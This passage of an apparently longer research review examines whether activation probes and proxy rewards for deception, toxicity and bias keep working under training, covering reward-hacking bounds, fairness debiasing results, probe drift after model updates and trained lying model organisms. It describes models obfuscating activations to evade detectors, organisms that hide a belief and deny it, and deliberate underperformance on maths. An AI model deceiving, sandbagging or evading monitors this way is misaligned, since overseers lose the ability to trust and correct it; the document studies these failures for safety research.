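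That point depends heavily on *r*. With the same proxy gain of 0.8, the guarantee runs out at a χ² of 1 if *r* is 0.6, and at about 32 if *r* is 0.99. A stronger correlation always gives a better guarantee, because the proxy gain is never larger than √χ². Dividing by *r* in the first bound might suggest the opposite, and Laidlaw and colleagues write in one place that the bound decreases with *r*, but their own lemma implies that it increases.

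A negative bound does not mean that optimisation will cause harm. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy improves on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The bound is also uninformative if the new policy does something the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so in practice χ² is more likely to be enormous than infinite, but the bound is still too loose to be useful.

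### Proxies that are safe at any distance

A developer can safely optimise a proxy without limit only if doing so never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They prove that, if every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

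Part of the proof mixes policies. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best on both and some other policy is worst on both. A mixed policy picks one of these two at random at the start and follows it. As the probability of picking the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.

For any other policy, one weighting of the coin matches it on the proxy and one matches it on the true reward. If these weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them does better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the weightings must be the same, and the two rewards must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a separate argument for policies that can't remember the result of a coin toss. The conclusion also holds if we consider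 only policies that are close to the best, or only those that act almost without randomness.

When there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three rooms, which all matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any choice that scores higher on those two rooms leaves at least as many rooms clean overall. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not safe, because the robot would then prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

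It is unclear which of these situations is closer to a real network. Its weights vary almost continuously, but a network of fixed size can't represent every possible policy. Still, a probe with any systematic blind spot is probably hackable, and the deception probes tested so far all have at least one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, even if training would never come across them. In practice, they recommend restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation.

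### What a KL penalty limits

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Both KL and χ² depend on the ratio *p*_new/*p*_ref, how many times more likely an output has become. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs. χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it is much more sensitive to outputs that used to be rare.

Suppose a model gives a certain evasive answer once in 1,000 responses before training and half the time afterwards. If its other answers keep their relative frequencies, KL is about 2.8 and χ² is about 249. If the answer had originally appeared once in a million responses, KL would be 6.2, a little more than double, but χ² would be about 250,000. A KL limit that seems moderate can therefore allow a shift far too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

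Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a proof that KL penalties can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. In that case, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. The proof doesn't apply to a probe score between 0 and 1, because such a score has no heavy tail. The proof might apply if a developer trained on the raw sum *w*·*h* + *b*, which has no upper limit.

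In practice, KL penalties often work reasonably well. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their language model with the best penalty of each type, the median true reward was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. Results varied more between runs with KL (a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.07 with χ²). The difference between the medians is small relative to that variation, so there is little reason to expect χ² to do better on average, although it may be more dependable.

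The choice of what the penalty compares can matter more than the choice between KL and χ². In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its individual actions, but over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on individual actions, the best true reward was −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. With a KL penalty on how often each situation and action occurred, it was −48.9. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties are identical for a model that answers a single prompt. They can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps, because small changes in its actions can lead it into very different situations.

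### When training changes the activations

All of these penalties compare the two policies' behaviour, and none compares their activations. This matters because the derivation of the bound assumes that the scoring function gives each text the same score before and after training, so the average can change only because the model writes different texts. Laidlaw and colleagues don't discuss probes, so applying their theorem to probes is an inference.

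A text classifier that nobody retrains satisfies the assumption, and so does a probe on a frozen copy of the model. The developer saves the model before training, feeds each new response to the saved copy and applies the probe to the copy's activations. The same text always produces the same activations and therefore the same score. A later section covers training with such rewards.

A probe on the model being trained does not satisfy the assumption, even if the probe is frozen, because training can change the activations it reads for the same text. The bound therefore covers changes in the model's outputs but not changes in its representations.

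A developer can use the frozen copy to separate the two. Suppose the average probe score was 0.70 before training and is 0.20 afterwards. If the new responses average 0.55 when run through the frozen copy, then 0.15 of the fall comes from the different text and 0.35 from the different encoding of that text. The developer could also run the old responses through the trained model. The two methods may divide the fall differently, for instance if the encoding has changed mainly for the kinds of text that the model now writes.

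The bound can't cover a representation change, as an extreme case shows. In the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, the outputs don't change, so χ² and KL are both zero, but a frozen probe's score could still change by any amount within its range. If the score improved by 0.8 standard deviations, the first bound with *r* = 0.9 and χ² = 0 would give a guaranteed true gain of 0.89, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed. This can't happen with a fixed scoring function, because the proxy gain is at most √χ². A gain above √χ² would therefore be a sign that the encoding has changed, though χ² is hard to estimate for a language model because it depends so much on rare outputs.

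If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, training can't change the representations it reads, but the model being trained can still write text that the probe wrongly scores as clean. This is ordinary reward hacking, and the bound does apply to it.

Deception raises a further difficulty because the bound also assumes that the true reward is fixed. Toxicity can be judged from the text of a response, so that label stays the same when the model changes. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and training can change that. If the model comes to believe a false statement it used to disbelieve, the statement is no longer a lie, even though it is still false. AgentDecept's labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's beliefs.

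### What one counterexample proves

Researchers have found that optimising against a detector can produce obfuscated activations while leaving the harmful behaviour intact. A probe and the behaviour it is meant to detect therefore don't agree in every state a model could be in. A model can produce the behaviour without the activation pattern the detector relied on, so a developer can't argue that the probe will keep working because the model needs that pattern to misbehave.

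The finding doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such states. Most training isn't aimed at defeating a detector, and training that is can reach states that other training would almost never reach. If the training signal depends only on behaviour, it doesn't directly reward the model for hiding from a probe, though the model's activations may still drift. If the signal includes the probe score, the model can lower that score either by behaving better or by obfuscating its activations. The fact that obfuscation is possible doesn't show which of the two training will favour.

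Experiments on reward hacking in general give only a loose idea of how often this happens. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxy rewards for several simulated environments and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Those settings were built to test whether flawed proxies lead to hacking, so the proportion can't be applied to probes. In some cases from the same literature, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training therefore don't show that later results will be good.

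To estimate how often training breaks the agreement between a probe and behaviour, researchers have to repeat realistic training and measure the behaviour separately from the probe each time. Even if 20 independent runs all preserved the agreement, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The estimate would apply only to similar models under similar training, because a stronger incentive to lower the probe score could change the rate.

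## What bias-removal research found about optimising internal measures

Fairness researchers met this problem first, in the late 2010s, when they wanted text classifiers to make decisions, for instance about job applicants, without using race, gender or age. Leaving these attributes out of the data isn't enough, because a network can infer them from a person's wording. Several groups therefore tried to remove the attributes from the network's activations, and judged success by an internal measure, such as how well a separate classifier could still predict the attributes from those activations.

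### Training against an adversary

One method trains the network against a probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested it on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. The two main tasks were predicting whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the author's race, gender and age, each reduced to two values. The race labels were estimated automatically from the author's location and words, so they are closer to dialect labels.

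1. An encoder, here a small recurrent network with one layer, reads the tweet and turns it into a vector *h*.
2. A classifier predicts the sentiment from *h*.
3. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the author's race from the same *h*.
4. Training improves both classifiers at their own tasks. On its way back to the encoder, however, the adversary's training signal has its sign reversed, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes race harder to predict. The encoder and the sentiment classifier together minimise (sentiment error) − λ × (adversary's error), where λ sets the strength of the pressure.
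5. When training is over, Elazar and Goldberg freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict race from *h*.

The adversary is a probe used in the training signal, but unlike a frozen probe, it keeps learning as the encoder changes. The new classifier in step 5 is a retrained probe.

Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, which suggests that the encoder had removed the information. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same data. They report the gap as 5.0 percentage points rather than 7.0, apparently because reversing the answers of a yes-or-no classifier with 49% accuracy would give 51%.

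| Main task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary | Gap to the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

Adversarial training reduced how accurately a new classifier could predict race from the sentiment encoder, from 14.5 to 6.0 percentage points above 50%, a drop of 59%. For gender, the drop was only 16%. The adversary's score was close to chance in both cases, so it did not reveal this difference.

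An accuracy of 56% is of little use for classifying a single tweet, but it is too high to be luck, because the standard error with 10,000 test tweets is only about half a percentage point. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, accuracy was higher still, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also trained and tested new classifiers on the training tweets alone. These recovered the attributes with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed the attributes even from the tweets it was trained on.

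Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. Training against five adversaries at once reduced recovery of race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Raising λ to 3 increased recovery, to 60.2%. Some of the remaining information seems to be in rare words. Tweets for which nearly all the new classifiers identified the author's group correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers were evenly split. Rare words get few updates during training, so the adversary has little chance to change how the encoder represents them.

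A recent study found the same pattern outside language. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from their gene activity. An adversary predicted the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset from the network's internal representation, and they trained the encoder against it. They updated the adversary five times for every two encoder updates to keep the adversary strong. Afterwards, a logistic regression, a simpler model than the adversary, still recovered the attributes above chance. Recovery mostly fell as they increased the adversarial pressure, but not steadily.

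Paul and colleagues suggest two reasons: the adversary may have too little capacity, or the attribute may be correlated with the target, so that removing it completely would damage the predictions. The second reason is plausible for the mouse data, since tissues and datasets can differ in the ages they cover, but it doesn't explain the tweet results, because Elazar and Goldberg had balanced race across happy and unhappy messages. Another possible reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, whereas a new classifier can be trained at length on a fixed encoder. If that were the full explanation, periodically restarting the adversary with fresh weights should have helped, but Elazar and Goldberg tried this and saw no improvement.

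In both experiments, two probes gave diverging results, one inside the training signal and one outside it. Neither experiment compared a probe with behaviour. Elazar and Goldberg prove that in their balanced set-up, if no classifier can recover the attribute, the main task's decisions satisfy the usual definitions of fairness. The converse doesn't hold, so the sentiment classifier may ignore the information about race that remains in *h*. They did not test whether it does.

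### Word embeddings that score as neutral

An internal score can also be misleading when researchers edit the representation directly. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings, which in older systems gave each word one fixed vector whatever its context. A common way to score the gender bias of a word such as "nurse" is to find a direction that separates male from female words and measure how far the word's vector lies along it. Debiasing removes or shrinks that part of the vector, which lowers the score.

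Debiasing can remove a word's measured gender bias and still leave the word grouped with others that share its stereotype. In a made-up example with two dimensions, the first coordinate is the gender direction, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.5), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.6) and "captain" at (−0.6, −0.5). Debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives all three words a bias score of zero. But on the second coordinate, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and words with the same stereotype tend to share many contexts, so they are similar along many of these dimensions.

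Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiasing methods and found that each substantially reduced bias by its own definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. The following figures come from a blog summary with the same title as the paper, *lipstick on a pig*. An automatic grouping of the words matched their gender bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing, compared with 92.5% after one method and 85.2% after the other. A classifier trained to predict a word's gender from its vector was 98% accurate before debiasing, and 88% and 96% accurate afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods should not be trusted to produce gender-neutral models.

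A linear probe also measures a single direction, so it shares this weakness. Whether the leftover information causes harm depends on the system that uses the embeddings.

### Internal scores and bias in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that work on debiasing embeddings assumed a lower internal score would mean less bias in applications. They knew of no research confirming this. They tested the most common internal score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses two sets of target words, such as career and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words.

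- For each target word, take its average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) to the male words, and subtract its average similarity to the female words.
- Average the results over the career words and over the family words, and take the difference.
- Divide by the standard deviation of the results over all target words.

If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the score is 1.6. A score of zero means that the two sets are equally close to the male words.

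To measure bias in behaviour, they compared error rates within two applications. One worked out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences where a physician hires a secretary because he, or she, is busy. A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and they compared its accuracy on tweets aimed at different groups. They debiased some embeddings, made others more biased, and trained the applications on the resulting embeddings.

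Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the applications that used them. In the pronoun task, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, embedding bias correlated with the gap in recall, the share of hateful tweets caught. This correlation was moderate and positive when they edited finished embeddings, but moderate and negative when they rebalanced the text from which the embeddings were learned. They advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

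Later work changed this conclusion for one of the two applications. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) noticed that the two scores mostly measured different biases. For example, one of the WEAT word lists concerns mathematics and the arts, whereas the pronoun test concerns occupations. They took the words for the internal score from the application's test data and repeated the analysis with 45 embeddings.

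| Behavioural measure | Correlation with WEAT, original word lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in the pronoun task | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender gap in hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Racial gap in hate speech detection | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

A second internal score, which uses a small classifier instead of cosines, correlated with the pronoun task at 0.56 to 0.67 once the words matched. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than whether it contains hateful words, while the pronoun task mainly involves linking an occupation with a gender, which is nearly what WEAT measures.

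In this comparison, Katô and Miyao not only matched the word lists used for scoring but also used expanded versions of the matched lists to raise and lower the bias of the embeddings. The high correlations therefore show that score and behaviour change together when researchers adjust exactly the associations an application depends on, but not that the score would track behaviour if the bias were changed in some other way. Even in the best case, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

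Methods that erase an attribute from a larger network give a more direct test of what happens to behaviour. One of them, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to read the attribute, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this with a new classifier. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) applied it to BERT and DeBERTa, two transformers that turn text into vectors for a classifier, and measured the typical difference between groups in the rate of correct answers. When the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute was race, the difference fell from 0.267 to 0.196 with BERT, with a small loss of accuracy. It fell further with DeBERTa, from 0.270 to 0.086, but accuracy also dropped from 77.5% to 63.3%, and a less accurate classifier has less room to treat groups differently. When the task was to predict people's occupations and the attribute was gender, the same procedure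 hardly changed the difference (from 0.136 to 0.131 with BERT, which was not statistically significant).

### Changing behaviour and measuring the representation

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) worked in the opposite direction, first reducing bias in the model's behaviour and then examining its internal representations. They trained RoBERTa, another transformer of the same kind, to predict occupations from short biographies, and changed the training data in three ways. Subsampling drops examples until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, oversampling repeats examples to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

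Their main behavioural measure is the correlation, across occupations, between the percentage of women in the occupation and the model's accuracy gap, which is the share of women it classifies correctly minus the share of men. A value near 1 means that the model closely follows the stereotype. Their internal measure, which they call compression, is higher when a probe can more easily learn to read gender from the activations.

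Finally, they froze each trained network except its last layer, which turns the activations into a predicted occupation, and retrained that layer on the original unbalanced data.

| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Stereotyping in behaviour | Stereotyping after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
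| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved stereotyping in behaviour but left gender almost as easy to read as before. Retraining the last layer brought most of the stereotyping back, so the improvement had been superficial. Scrubbing made gender much harder to read but barely reduced stereotyping on this measure, although it did more on some others.

Orgad and colleagues also trained a last layer on top of a RoBERTa whose weights stayed fixed. Subsampling reduced bias there too, with a stereotyping score of 0.15, even though the activations could not change. A probe on those activations would therefore have given identical scores before and after. A single layer is enough to determine whether the model uses information that its activations contain.

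The paper concludes that how easily a probe can read gender is a useful warning sign of superficial debiasing, but the evidence varies a good deal by task. In the pronoun task, this internal measure accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In occupation prediction, it accounted for only 5% of the variation in stereotyping, rising to 30% after the last layer was retrained. The table also contains a counterexample, since the subsampled and scrubbed models end up almost level at 0.70 and 0.71 despite a twofold difference in the internal measure.

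In one control, a RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 on ease of reading gender, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original data. The biographies contain many clues to gender, and even an untrained network preserves many of them. A new probe that recovers an attribute may be reading what is obvious from the text, so recovery is weak evidence that the model has learned to infer the attribute, and even weaker evidence that it uses it.

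Behaviour and representation can also improve together. The main method in *BLIND* uses no labels for race or gender. Instead, a second classifier is trained on the model's activations to predict whether the model will get an example right. When its prediction is correct and confident, Orgad and Belinkov assume that the model is relying on a shortcut, and give the example less weight in training. In occupation prediction with BERT, the stereotyping score fell from 0.81 to 0.69. The more strongly the method reweighted the examples, the harder it was to extract gender, or race in the sentiment task, with new probes, though the trend was noisy. Training did not reward the model for hiding either attribute from a probe, which makes these results easier to believe. However, behaviour and representation do not always improve together. In earlier work on models that relied on quirks of their training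 data, Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing made the biased features easier to extract.

### From demographic attributes to honesty and harm

Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking the result of adversarial training with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. The same check is needed when a deception probe has served as a training signal, and this is the lesson that carries over most directly. Wehner and Fritz apply the check to toxicity by retraining probes, as a later section describes.

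Katô and Miyao's result also matters for measuring honesty. "Gender bias" covered several different things, and two scores with that name were uncorrelated until their content was matched. "Deception" is at least as broad. If a probe for false statements of fact stops agreeing with a behavioural test of concealment after the model is trained further, the first possibility to rule out is that the two never measured the same thing.

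Other parts of this research apply less well to large models, because the experiments used small ones: a one-layer recurrent encoder, fixed word vectors, and transformers with at most a few hundred million parameters. The Llama model in the best-known deception results has 70 billion. A larger network has more room to encode a property in several places at once, which might make the property harder to erase and easier to recover, but none of these experiments tests this.

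A more basic difference is that race and gender were properties of the input, whereas deception is something a model does. Training could not change who had written a tweet, and the encoder wrote no text of its own, so only the representation could change. The bound on proxy rewards doesn't cover changes of that kind. The fairness results show that training will change the representation when nothing else can change. They don't show how often it would do so in a model that could stop lying instead.

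Fairness researchers also had a different aim. They wanted the attribute gone, so they counted it as a failure if a new classifier could recover it. A developer who uses a probe to detect deception wants deception to remain readable, so it would be good news if a new probe worked after the old one had stopped working. But training a new probe requires labelled examples. Elazar and Goldberg had a race label for every tweet, while a developer whose model has found a new way to deceive may have no labelled examples of it.

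## What happens to a probe when only behaviour is trained

A probe can stop working even when training rewards only behaviour, because the model's activations may drift. If a probe fails in an experiment that trains a model against it, the failure is not evidence that the model learned to evade the probe if training on behaviour alone would also have broken it.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

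Developers often change a model after fitting a probe to it. They may quantise it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan (2026) tested frozen probes after all of these updates in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

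Duan fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties of a prompt:

- **Harmfulness:** whether the prompt is harmful.
- **High stakes:** whether the prompt describes a high-stakes situation. These prompts are artificial and come from templates.
- **Personal data:** whether the prompt contains personal information.
- **Refusal:** whether a prompt that sounds dangerous really is. The labels describe the prompts and don't record whether the model refused.

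Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of it on different random parts of the training data. The twelve updates were five forms of quantisation, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data), the same three adapters merged into the original weights, and one QLoRA adapter for safety. This gave 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells, but three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520. In each cell, the frozen probe scored the same test prompts, with the same labels, before and after the update, so any loss of accuracy came from a change in representation.

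| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (all forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little damage, probably because, unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to keep the model's outputs unchanged, and the methods Duan tested seem to preserve most of the activations too. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, as expected, since a merged adapter performs nearly the same computation as a separate one.

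QLoRA's figure is worse than LoRA's, but the two are not directly comparable, because QLoRA's comes from safety training alone and LoRA's is an average over three kinds of training data. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells also come from just eight training runs, four adapters on each of two models. When Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, so the general pattern is probably not an accident of one run.

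Large drops in AUROC, of 0.05 or more, were much more common for some properties than for others. They occurred in 57.1% of the cells for personal data, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. These percentages include the quantised cells, which rarely had large drops, so they understate the rate after fine-tuning. For personal data, 360 of 630 cells had a large drop. Quantisation caused only 16 large drops across all four properties, so at least 344 of the 360 were among the 420 fine-tuned cells, a rate of at least 82%. The same calculation for refusal gives between 8% and 12%.

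The subject of the training does not reliably predict which probe will fail. In a follow-up test, the personal-data probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of three updates, though only one update concerned personal data. This suggests that the result for personal data did not arise simply because the adapters taught the models to remove such data. Safety training also left the refusal probes fairly stable.

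Duan made better predictions with a statistical model that used measurements of the probes and activations taken before the update. For a family of updates absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model absent from its training data, it was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). This is not surprising with only two models to learn from, but it limits how far a developer could rely on such predictions.

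### Moved or erased

To find out whether fine-tuning had erased the properties or only changed how the models represent them, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations.

A second test needed no labels at all.

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, and pair up the activations.
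2. Fit a map *A* that turns each updated activation into something as close as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. For new prompts, apply *A* to the updated model's activations and give the result to the frozen probe.

Of the 216 cells in this test, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan's criterion was generous, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but recovery was nearly complete for personal data, the worst-affected property. Its best repaired probes had AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As checks, Duan mismatched the pairs of activations and, separately, replaced the map with a random rotation. Both changes made the scores much worse.

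The map was fitted without labels, so it can't have learned to recognise personal data. The updated activations must still differ between prompts that contain personal data and prompts that don't, and the old probe can detect this difference after a simple realignment.

Training can even make a property easier for a probe to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes at several stages of training of OLMo-3, an open model, to classify statements as true or false. For any given number of labels, the probes made fewer errors on the models produced by supervised fine-tuning and preference learning, and on the final model, than on the base model.

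Duan's result may not extend to deception, which none of the four probes measured. All four measured properties of the prompt, which a model has to process in order to respond, so it would be surprising if light fine-tuning erased that information. Even a RoBERTa with random weights preserved clues to gender in the experiments of Orgad and colleagues. Whether a model is lying can't simply be read from the prompt, so that information may not survive training in the same way.

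### Stable rankings, unstable alarms

AUROC can also make a probe look more reliable than it is. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model, such as the instruction-tuned version of a base model. In 18 such tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

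The two most extreme results both involve versions of Mistral-7B.

| Update | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to Instruct v0.1 | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1% to 15% | 40% to 79% |
| Instruct v0.1 to Instruct v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | Down to about a twentieth of the old rate | 74% to 37% |

In the second case, the probe ranked prompts almost as well as before but missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones. A shift or stretch in all the scores is enough to cause this. In most cases, Shire and Kim could estimate the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 from the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. In the nine tests of their first series, running stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to target, though this doesn't necessarily restore the old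 detection rate.

Training may not be the only cause of these shifts. Seven of the updates Shire and Kim considered, including the one that halved detection, also changed the model's configuration. In the first series, which accounts for eight of the ten increases, they gave the base and instruction-tuned models the same raw text, without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive.

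According to Shire and Kim's summary, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes from base models remained usable, as judged by AUROC, on instruction-tuned successors and on distilled ones, which are trained on the outputs of another model. On the distilled models, however, the probes at their default threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

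These results also raise doubts about how often fine-tuning damages AUROC itself. Shire and Kim trained nine LoRA versions of Mistral-7B and found a median change of about −0.009, much smaller than Duan's −0.037. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses, which Shire and Kim put at between 0.051 and 0.097 on average across layers. Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse requests and tested the probes on XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal probes, the most stable of the four. The three studies differ in models, data and training, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. Duan's figures, such as 43%, therefore can't serve as general failure rates.

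### Lies instilled by training

The best evidence on deception comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The study used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study it.

A weakness of existing organisms for this purpose is that their false statements may not be lies. Training may have changed what the model believes, or taught it to produce the false statement as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found little evidence that the organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Asking the model doesn't settle whether it is lying, because it may confess falsely. Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many organisms, confessed to behaviours it had never learned on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with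 at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

They therefore built 13 organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Between them, the organisms had seven hidden behaviours, including inventing academic citations and deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. Each organism took five steps to make.

1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it when asked.
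2. Have another model generate about 2,000 questions, some of which should bring out the behaviour and some of which should not.
3. Collect the original model's reasoning and answers under that system prompt.
4. Have GPT-5.5 make small edits so that the responses fit the intended behaviour better.
5. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the original model on the edited responses.

This training does not use a detector. One model organism learned that its user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user is a woman and wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny knowing it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

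Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender organisms built from Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of these tasks, compared with 78% for those built from Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence than earlier organisms offered, but it is not conclusive because the training data included the reasoning as well as the answers.

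For comparison, they made a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, called Varied Deception. System prompts told the models either to be honest or to lie, for a range of reasons, and the questions were ones that each model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. Four detectors then tried to identify the lies:

- **The Apollo probe** follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with honest and deceptive instructions before the same unfinished facts.
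- **The Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no. Its training examples are honest and false answers about which country a city is in.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", without looking at activations.
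- **The judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and its answer.

Detection of lies told under instruction improved with model capability. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and a published capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. The trend is loose, since the Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 balanced accuracy on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, compared with 0.93 on the less capable Qwen 3.5 27B.

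The results were much worse for lies that training had instilled. The last column of the table below is a control in which Qwen 3.5 27B received the system prompt about the user's gender without any fine-tuning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, Varied Deception | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, Varied Deception | AUROC, organisms | Balanced accuracy, gender prompt without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
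| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
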